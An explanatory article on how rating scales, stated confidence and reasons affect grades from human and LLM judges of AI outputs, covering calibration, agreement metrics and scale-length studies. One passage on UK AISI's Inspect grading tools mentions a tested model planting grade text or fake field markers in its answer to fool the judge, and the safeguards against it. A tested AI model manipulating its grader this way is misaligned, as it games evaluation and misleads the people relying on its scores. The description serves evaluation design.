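# Grading AI outputs: how rating scales, stated confidence and reasons affect human and LLM judgements

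## What is a grade, and when is it calibrated?

A grade is a judgement of an answer's quality in a form that people can count, average and compare. Developers, safety institutes and academic researchers collect thousands of grades to find out how well AI systems perform. A program can grade answers to questions that have one short correct answer. An explanation, a summary or a piece of medical advice needs a grader, which is a person or a model that reads the answer and judges it. The grade depends partly on the answer and partly on what the evaluator asked the grader to provide.

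Suppose someone asks an AI system why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth, and it replies: "The Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to orbit the Earth. The two periods match by coincidence." The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong because the Earth's tidal pull slowed the Moon's spin until the periods matched. An evaluator could ask for a grade for this reply in several ways.

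| Request | A grade the reply might get |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 3 |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 55 |
| A choice between this reply and one claiming that the Moon does not spin | This reply |
| Pass or fail, with a confidence | Fail, 70% sure |
| Pass or fail, with a reason | Fail: the match is no coincidence |

All of these grades are defensible, but they support different conclusions about the system. A pass-or-fail grade gives no credit for the half of the reply that is right, and a comparison with a worse rival doesn't record the error in the other half. The 3 out of 5 means little until the evaluator supplies anchors (descriptions of the scale points, such as "5 = excellent") or a rubric (written criteria for each grade). Scoring one answer on its own is called pointwise grading, and choosing between two is called pairwise grading. A grade can also be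 a count. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of counting the mistakes in a response, which would give a count of one here.

### People and models as graders

Free text takes more work to mark than multiple choice, but evaluators use it anyway because they learn more from it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe this trade-off in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, drawing on months of testing at the same institute. Code can mark some free text by searching for expected strings or numbers, but it fails when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on one benchmark. One fault was that the checker rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….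 After engineers fixed this and other problems and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

Evaluators still check other graders against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore also use large language models (LLMs) as graders, called LLM judges or autograders. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five prompting methods on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The simplest method matched or beat non-expert people in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money, though the human results came from only a small pilot. LLM judges also have systematic biases. For example, UK AISI lists biases towards outputs from models of the same family, longer outputs, and certain styles and keywords.

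### How a judge prompt is built

In the simplest LLM judge design that Dev and colleagues tested, a single prompt contains the grading instruction, a scoring scale that describes every possible score, the question and the answer. Within a benchmark, only the question and the answer change from one item to the next.

UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the documentation for the grading tools in the institute's Inspect software, describes the same structure in more detail. The default prompt contains the question, the answer, a criterion and the instructions. For the Moon question, the reply would fail if the criterion were "the answer should attribute the match to tidal forces" but would pass if it were "the answer should mention that the Moon rotates once per orbit". The instructions tell the judge to reason first and to finish with the word GRADE and a letter, C for correct or I for incorrect. Software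 then extracts the last such grade from the output, because an earlier one may be part of the reasoning or text that the tested model planted in its answer. Markers around each field carry a random code, new for every request, so that the tested model cannot fake the end of the answer field.

A final score can depend on settings that its readers never see. An evaluator can allow partial credit, which counts as 0.5 by default, or use a panel of judges, where more than half must agree on a grade. If the evaluator doesn't name a judge, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers. Most providers also run models with some randomness by default, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next. Reducing the randomness reduces this variation but does not always remove it.

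Pairwise prompts also vary. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used three. In the first, the judge names the better answer. In the second, it scores both answers, and the higher score wins. In the third, it picks one of five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

### Three uses of the word "calibrated"

Anthropic advises evaluators to calibrate LLM judges closely against human experts. Almost everyone in the field would agree, but they would not all mean the same thing. To test a grader, an evaluator needs reference labels, the grades that count as correct for the purpose of the test. These are usually verified answers or the pooled view of experts. "Calibrated" can then describe three different relations:

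- **The grades match the reference labels.** A judge that gives 4 where experts give 3 is out of calibration in this sense. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) leaves the judge as it is and learns a mapping from its raw scores to human-aligned ones. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) likewise adjusts the scores of judges that sit consistently above or below human annotators.
- **The confidence matches the accuracy.** Of the verdicts that a judge gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. This is what Radharapu and colleagues mean by a calibrated judge.
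- **The total matches the true rate.** If a judge passes 70% of a system's answers, 70% of them should really be good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a human-labelled "calibration dataset" to repair this total.

A judge can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, if half the answers in a test set are good, and a judge passes all the good ones and half of the bad ones, it is right 75% of the time. If it states 75% confidence on every verdict, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its pass rate is 75% when only 50% of the answers are good.

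Some papers use "calibration" even more loosely. *PRECISE* (2026) calls Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration excellent because nearly all relevant search results scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones scored 0.4 or less. This is evidence that the scores separate relevant results from irrelevant ones well, but it does not establish that results scored at 0.8 are relevant 80% of the time.

### Agreement between grades

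The most familiar measure of agreement is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It doesn't measure whether the numbers are equal. If humans grade four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the judge's grades are all one point too high.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore prefer the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement, meaning agreement on the numbers themselves as well as on the ranking. For a single grader, it is the share of the variation in the grades that comes from differences between the answers:

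$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1)=\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}}+V_{\text{graders}}+V_{\text{rest}}}$$

The three terms are the variance between answers, the variance between the graders' average grades, and the remaining variance. In the example these are 1.67, 0.5 and 0, so ICC(A,1) is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. ICC(A,k) measures the reliability of the average over *k* graders. It uses the same formula, but with the last two terms of the denominator each divided by *k*, which gives 0.87 in the example.

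An ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. If the human grades had been 2, 2, 3, 3 and the judge's 3, 3, 4, 4, the judge would have made the same one-point error throughout, but ICC(A,1) would have been 0.40. A low ICC may therefore result from either a poor judge or a test set of similar answers. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between two grades, is 1 point in both cases because it doesn't depend on how much the answers differ. Dividing MAE by the range of the scale gives a normalised error, which is 0.25 here because a scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4 points. Evaluators can use normalised error to compare results across scales, which is useful because the length of the scale itself affects how well humans and LLMs agree.

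Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same grades were assigned to answers at random. It works with missing grades and any number of graders, and the analyst chooses how to weight large gaps between grades relative to small ones. With squared gaps, alpha is 0.71 in the four-answer example. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for chance agreement between two graders.

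*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compared an LLM judge's five-level scores with the pooled labels of five experts on 135 examples. The judge matched the experts' level exactly on only 66.7% of the examples, but was within one level on 98.5%. A kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 found between pairs of experts. Readers need that range to interpret the 0.84, because they can't tell from the number alone how hard the task is.

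### Confidence against accuracy

Two measures dominate the study of confidence. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the verdicts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

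The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. A judge that states 90% on every verdict and is right on 75% of them has an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21. If it had stated 75% throughout, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.1875. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

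The remaining 0.1875 comes from not knowing which verdicts are wrong. A second judge, also right on 75% overall, might state 95% confidence on half of its verdicts and 55% on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.1475. Only the second judge helps an evaluator choose which doubtful verdicts to send to a human, a difference that ECE does not measure.

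Low calibration error doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error. An easy test set can also make a judge look better calibrated. When Radharapu and colleagues asked Llama 8B to write out its confidence as a judge, its ECE was 0.174 on a benchmark of answer correctness and 0.038 on the easier RewardBench, where high confidence was more often justified. ECE also depends on the number of bins, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the binning is the same.

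Much published work on confidence measures the model that answers, not the grader. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, the tested model gives each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%, and a separate model, o3-mini, checks the answer. The calibration error is meant to describe the tested model, so a marking error by o3-mini would count as though the tested model had misjudged itself. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also scores the answering model, using 200 four-option questions and 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its baseline, random guessing at 25% confidence, has a Brier score of 0.1875. The judge above, who is right three times in four and states 75% confidence, has the same score, so Brier scores should be reported alongside accuracy.

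People who read an answer and estimate its chance of being right are acting as graders, and their confidence can be worse calibrated than the model's own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read standard explanations from models of the time had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the models themselves.

Grade and confidence can also merge into one number. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) asked judges from TinyLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a single correctness value between 0 and 1, and treated that value as a confidence. A value of 0.5 for the reply about the Moon could mean that half of the reply is right, or that the reply has an even chance of being right.

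### The reported total

Lee and colleagues describe a pass-or-fail judge by its sensitivity, the share of truly good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of truly bad answers that it fails. The pass rate to expect is then

pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a rate of 54% for a system whose true rate is 40%, and 84% for one whose true rate is 90%. It overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. At a true rate of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported rate is exactly right, although 15% of the individual verdicts are wrong. The judge also shrinks differences between systems. It reports true rates of 40% and 60% as 54% and 66%, reducing a 20-point gap to 12 points. When sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate.

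Missing grades also affect the overall score. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves a sample out of the average if it cannot read the judge's grade. A run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade therefore reports an accuracy of 50%, based on two of the four samples. If unreadable grades are more common on long or muddled answers, the score covers an easier set than the one the evaluator chose. Anthropic suggests letting a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks information, which discourages invented grades, but someone must still decide how to count the unknowns.

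### When experts disagree about the reference label

All of these measures treat the reference label as the truth, but experts can disagree about a label without either being mistaken if no criterion settles the matter. For example, one astronomer might fail the reply about the Moon because the question asked "why" and the stated cause is wrong, while another might pass it because matching periods keep one face towards us.

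Such splits are common in expert work. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI responses to medical questions met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Which physician was grading accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so harsh or lenient individuals were not the main reason. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-specified test cases would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but probably not much, since even missing context explained only about 3% of it.

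These splits limit how often any judge can agree with the physicians. When two physicians disagree, a pass-or-fail verdict matches only one of them. If every case had two physicians and 22.5% of cases were split, even an ideal judge would match at most about 89% of individual verdicts. The pooled label is a weak standard on the hardest cases. *AcuityBench* (2026), which concerns how urgently patients need care, had a physician review 20 highly ambiguous cases. The physician agreed with the expert panel's median on 6 of them and with GPT-5.4's label on 10. One reviewer and 20 cases are too few to show that the model is better than the panel, but they do show that a mismatch with the panel is weak evidence of error on such cases.

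When graders disagree, researchers usually pool their opinions. Dev and colleagues treat averaged expert scores as the truth in one of their benchmarks, Li and colleagues use the mean of twelve annotators, and Lee and colleagues assume that any human disagreement has been resolved beforehand. Pooling works tolerably for grades but causes trouble for confidence. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) consider a perfect predictor of human votes on a language task with 100 votes per item. If 60 people in 100 choose a label, it gives that label 60%. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is about 75%. Its ECE is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier. Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the whole distribution of human votes.

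*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the share of people who choose a label is not the probability that the label is correct. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though the vote share stays near 60%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection with results on tasks with known answers. Across 39 human-labelled datasets, vote shares were underconfident, with an average expected calibration error of about 12 percentage points. Dawid-Skene, a statistical method that estimates each annotator's error pattern, was overconfident.

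Each position is right for a different kind of question. When a question has a factual answer and people disagree only because some of them make mistakes, the majority's share of the vote tends to understate the probability that the majority is right. When the criterion can be read in two ways, there is no further fact to estimate, and the distribution of votes is the better target.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, attribute part of the problem to how raters are asked to respond. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one, and people and LLM judges may choose differently. The evaluator then records a disagreement even though both saw the same ambiguity. They propose asking raters for every option they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" with instructions to use it in exactly this situation.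 When they compared five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic comments, the judge that the usual validation ranked best performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected.

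## How many points should the scale have?

An evaluator can report the same grades as different percentages. Suppose a grader gives ten answers the grades 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The pass rate is 50% if a 4 is needed to pass, and 80% if a 3 is enough. The mean is 3.4, which is 68% of the maximum grade but only 60% of the way from 1 to 5.

The threshold can also reverse a comparison. A second system that gets a 3 on every answer has a lower mean than the first, 3.0, and none of its answers pass at a threshold of 4. At a threshold of 3, all of them pass, and its pass rate is 20 percentage points higher than the first system's. A reader can calculate all of these figures from the ten grades but can't recover the grades from a pass rate.

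So far this is only arithmetic on grades already collected. The number of points on the scale may also change how graders judge.

### People on short and long scales

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, review earlier advice that ranges from two points to more than twenty. They asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate the service at a store or restaurant they knew. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, one for each length from 2 to 11 points and one where they wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them did it again.

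People's ratings were least consistent on the shortest scales. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.88, 0.86 and 0.89 on two, three and four points. It reached 0.94 on eight and nine points, then fell to 0.90 on the 101-point scale, a small but statistically significant drop. The researchers measured validity as the correlation with an overall rating of the same store or restaurant. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, with no significant differences between scales. People's opinions of the scales differed far more. They gave the two-point scale 18 out of 100 for how well it let them express their feelings and the 101-point scale 79, though they found the longest scale the slowest and hardest to use. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points. However, their respondents were rating their own experiences, so the experiment shows whether people repeat their ratings, not whether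 two graders agree about the same answer.

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to 30 questions with two to nine options each. Reliability and validity improved as the options increased, but hardly at all beyond seven, and the best number lay between four and seven. Simulated respondents don't get tired or wonder what separates a 6 from a 7, so this result mostly reflects the detail lost when a range of opinions has to fit into a few options. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Simms similarly doubts that more than six options help much, and prefers an even number because it removes the middle option that lets people avoid taking a side.

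The number of points can also change the average rating. Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, asked 735 members of the public eight questions by telephone. One group answered on a 5-point scale, one on a 7-point scale and one on a 10-point scale. After conversion to a common scale out of ten, the 5-point and 7-point groups had the same mean, and the 10-point group's mean was 0.3 points lower. The spread of the ratings hardly differed between groups. A company that switched its survey from five points to ten might therefore see its converted satisfaction score fall even if its customers were just as satisfied.

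Researchers have also tried grading generated language on continuous scales, where a rater can choose any value in a range. Li and colleagues cite Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) and van der Lee and colleagues (2019) as finding that human raters tend to be more consistent with each other on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse or two-point ones. This agrees with psychology research showing that very short scales are weak. Survey evidence suggests that a scale gains most of the benefit by about seven points, and the finding on continuous scales doesn't show that people need a hundred.

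### LLM judges on short and long scales

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B, all without extended reasoning. The students waited about a week or more between scales. Both students and judges could give fractional ratings on all three scales.

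The table gives the ICC between the average human rating and the average LLM rating.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
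| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The scales rank in the same order overall on normalised error (0.111, 0.122 and 0.115). The 0–5 scale's lead is small. If we treat the ICC as an ordinary correlation over 150 items, the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from about 0.80 to 0.89. MT-Bench has only 25 items, and the interval around its ICC of 0.570 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so its different ordering of the scales may be due to chance. Comparisons between scales are somewhat more certain than these intervals suggest, because the same items were rated on each.

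Results differ much more between benchmarks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, the human panel was highly reliable on summaries, with an ICC of 0.930, but the LLM panel reached only 0.573. The LLM judges disagreed with each other as well as with people. MT-Bench has the lowest ICC in the 0–5 column, but also the lowest normalised error, at 0.085. People and LLM judges gave similar ratings there, and the ICC was low largely because the ratings varied little between answers.

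Individual judges were also less consistent across scales on open-ended work. When Li and colleagues compared each judge's scores on the three scales, the average ICC was 0.96 for moral decisions but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.48. If changing the scale only relabelled a fixed opinion, all of these figures would be close to 1.

A few of the students may account for much of the weak result for 0–10. The reliability of the six men's ratings fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while that of the six women's stayed at 0.93. Agreement between the men and the judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and between the women and the judges only from 0.831 to 0.805. With six people in each group, one or two who used the 0–10 scale unusually could produce such a gap. The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the scale or the group of students. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with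 the human panel ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. Each model used four scales (1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1 and 0–100) and three levels of prompt detail, which makes 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence, but only on the 1–7 scale, so the researchers converted all the models' scores to 1–7 before comparing them.

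The errors below are mean absolute errors against the average human score. Bias is how far the ratings from a design were too high or too low overall, ignoring direction and averaged across designs. Both are in points on the 1–7 scale.

| Judge's scale | Sentiment error | Toxicity error | Toxicity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0–1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
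| 0–100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The two finer scales did slightly better on both tasks. The scale from −3 to 3 didn't make sentiment ratings worse, but it inflated toxicity ratings, probably because of the zero in the middle. Zero naturally means neutral when rating sentiment, but a judge rating toxicity may take it to mean "no toxicity", even though a harmless sentence belongs at −3. A zero converts to 4 out of 7. Changing the scale alone shifted one toxicity judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points. Among the other scales, the average shift in toxicity bias was only 0.07 points.

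More detailed prompts reduced that problem. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task and the meaning of a few points. The middle one added instructions and three examples, and the longest described every point and added principles, a procedure and further examples. The average error on toxicity fell from 0.68 with the shortest prompt to 0.64 with the middle one and 0.50 with the longest. The average error on sentiment, where people agreed more closely with each other, fell only from 0.39 to 0.36.

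No model was the best judge across all twelve combinations of prompt and scale. Five different models came first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth when scoring from 0 to 100. An evaluator who compared judges on only one scale could easily mistake an effect of the scale for a lasting difference between models. Averaging the scores of three judges built on different models cut the bias by 35% on toxicity and 37% on sentiment, a larger reduction than Vaugrante and Hagendorff got from averaging one model's scores over three scales.

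### Why the two experiments disagree

The differences behind this disagreement are small. In Li and colleagues' data, 0–5 beats 0–100 by 0.4% of the scale's range. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, 0–100 beats 1–7 by 0.08 points averaged over both tasks, or 1.3% of the range.

Rounding probably explains most of the second result. An average of 10 or 15 human ratings is often a number like 3.4. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot give that answer, but a judge on a 0–100 scale can answer 40, which converts to exactly 3.4. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds about 1/12 to the variance of the errors. If the errors on the 0–100 scale follow a bell curve, rounding alone would raise them from 0.33 to about 0.40 on sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 on toxicity. The measured errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61, so the judges may not have judged any better on the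 finer scale. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their judges did not have to round to whole numbers on the short one.

Another difference is that Vaugrante and Hagendorff held the human ratings fixed, so only the judges' behaviour could change with the scale. In the other experiment, people and judges both changed scales, so a scale could score badly because people used it differently. That would fit the dip among the male students at 0–10, and perhaps the lower average Dawes found on the ten-point scale.

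Differences in metrics or tasks are less likely to explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues got the same overall order from ICC and from normalised error. Both experiments included toxicity, and their results still differed. On ToxiGen, normalised error was 0.130 on the 0–5 scale and 0.152 on the 0–100 scale. Differences between the models are harder to rule out, since one set of judges was older and answered without reasoning. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give current models and people the same scales, with fractions allowed in one condition and forbidden in the other.

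An evaluator can choose a scale without waiting for that experiment. If the human reference labels are averages on a 1–7 scale, the LLM judge should be able to give values between the whole numbers, using either fractions or a scale with more points. If people and LLM judges will grade side by side on a new form, the evidence slightly favours a 0–5 scale with fractions.

### Grades cluster on round numbers

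LLM judges use far fewer grades than a long scale offers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) collected 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. The scores clustered at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and also at 75, 85 and 95. People favour round numbers too, but MeasuringU's *do people use all response options* reports that survey respondents used every option, even on eleven-point questions.

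Newer models still favour round numbers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B grade 15,406 answers using several scoring formats. On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's.

A count of the distinct scores still overstates the detail, because some appear thousands of times and others once. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of levels,

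$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that get grade $k$. The sum is the chance that two answers drawn at random have the same grade. If a judge used ten grades equally often, *D* would be 10. For the ten grades at the start of this discussion, *D* is 4.2. Turned into passes and fails, they have 2 effective levels with the threshold at 4, and 1.5 with the threshold at 3. In the experiment, *D* was 7 to 10 for the 0–100 scale and 3.3 to 4.2 for 1–5. Offering twenty times as many points bought two to three times as much detail.

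Some judges use even less of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. In one comparison, all 15 of its grades were either 3.5 or 7.5, which is close to pass/fail grading, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses.

Clustering matters little when an evaluator only wants a rough average, but it matters more near a pass mark. If a judge gives many 80s and almost no scores from 81 to 84, raising the pass mark from 80 to 81 can fail a large share of the answers, while raising it again to 85 fails very few more.

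It can also distort a conversion between scales. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade identical answers on thirteen numerical ranges and converted every score to 0–100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 from the 0–5 scale, 93.3 from both 0–10 and 0–100, and 89.9 from a deliberately odd range of 0.74 to 1.48. Across the benchmarks, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points from the 0–5 grade. Some would probably have differed even if the judge had graded twice on the same scale, but the results from the odd ranges are too different for that to explain everything.

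The raw scores show that the damage depends on how close a number the judge favours lies to the end of the range, rather than on how strange the range looks. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 to 58.5% of answers, apparently treating it as a natural top mark, although 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On a range of 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave 2.0, but this did little damage because 2.0 converts to 95.

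Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the problem, as did using a stronger judge. For the 6.2–7.2 range on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the instruction cut the share of grades that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where excellence is a matter of opinion, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's grades moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Larger models were not always more stable, since Qwen3 8B was steadier than Qwen3 32B.

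Kim and colleagues also found that tasks such as writing and instruction-following were more sensitive to the choice of scale than tasks with checkable answers. They always made the highest number the best grade; a reversed scale, with 1 as the best grade, raises separate labelling problems. Few evaluators would choose a range like 6.2 to 7.2, so the four-point gap between 0–5 and 0–10 on Arena-Hard matters more in practice. It is large enough to change the ranking of two closely matched systems if they were graded on different scales.

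### Pass or fail

The case for dropping scales altogether comes mainly from practitioners. According to hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), part of a guide to AI evaluation for engineers, annotators cannot agree on what separates a 3 from a 4, and they choose middle ratings to avoid hard decisions. The guide argues that pass/fail grading makes them decide, is faster, and needs smaller samples to detect a difference. To track gradual progress, it suggests splitting a quality into several pass/fail checks, such as one for each of five facts an answer should include.

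These arguments are based on experience, without data, and the one about sample size is doubtful. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, graders score answers accurately, and the pass mark is in the middle. To detect a small improvement, an evaluator needs about 57% more answers with pass/fail than with the full range of scores, because pass/fail ignores how far each answer is from the pass mark. The guide's claim can hold only if the finer grades are mostly noise. Forcing a decision also causes problems when both verdicts are reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues showed with their "maybe" option.

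The suggestion to use several checks is stronger, but in effect it restores a longer scale. Five pass/fail checks add up to a score from 0 to 5, and each point has a definite meaning. The reply about the Moon would score 1 out of 2 if one check were whether it mentions a single rotation per orbit and the other were whether it gives the right cause. Weighting is still a problem, because a plain total counts a fatal error and a missing detail equally.

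Changing to two options may also make a model's judgements more positive or more negative. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked several models to judge value statements and the sentiment of texts as a person would. The models gave more negative judgements with two options than with a continuous scale. If the same happened in grading, a judge might fail answers that it would have scored above the midpoint on a continuous scale. However, these models were imitating survey respondents, not grading AI outputs.

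Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide better evidence on pass/fail grading itself. They had ten models judge 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and gave them the verified answers. Each model judged with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 designs. The verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average, and no design fell below 92.7%. The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, meaning wrong answers that it passed. This differs from the share of wrong answers that pass, so a judge that made only two errors in 600, both false positives, would have a leniency of 100%.

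Their error counts and leniency figures are enough to work out how each kind of judge would distort the tested system's score. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts in total, and the models together gave 12,000 at each level of prompt detail.

| Judge or prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Distortion of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
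| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41.1% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |
| Shortest prompt, all models | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| Longest prompt, all models | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differ by only 1.5 points in accuracy, but they would report scores more than 6 points apart for the same answers. Gemini may have favoured answers from a related model, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff note. The longest prompt made the judges slightly less accurate but made the overall score almost exactly right, because false fails rose until they nearly equalled false passes. Part of that rise may reflect a change of criterion, since the longest prompt told judges to fail an answer whose reasoning contained a critical error, even if its final result looked plausible.

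Reasoning effort made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.4% with low effort and 96.5% with the default, while leniency was 66.9% and 69.2%. The labels partly depend on the judges, because where at least 90% of the designs agreed, their majority verdict became the correct one. People settled only the remaining 47 items. An error that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as a correct verdict. Changing the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts on those 47 items, so the hard cases remained a matter of judgement even with a pass-or-fail scale.

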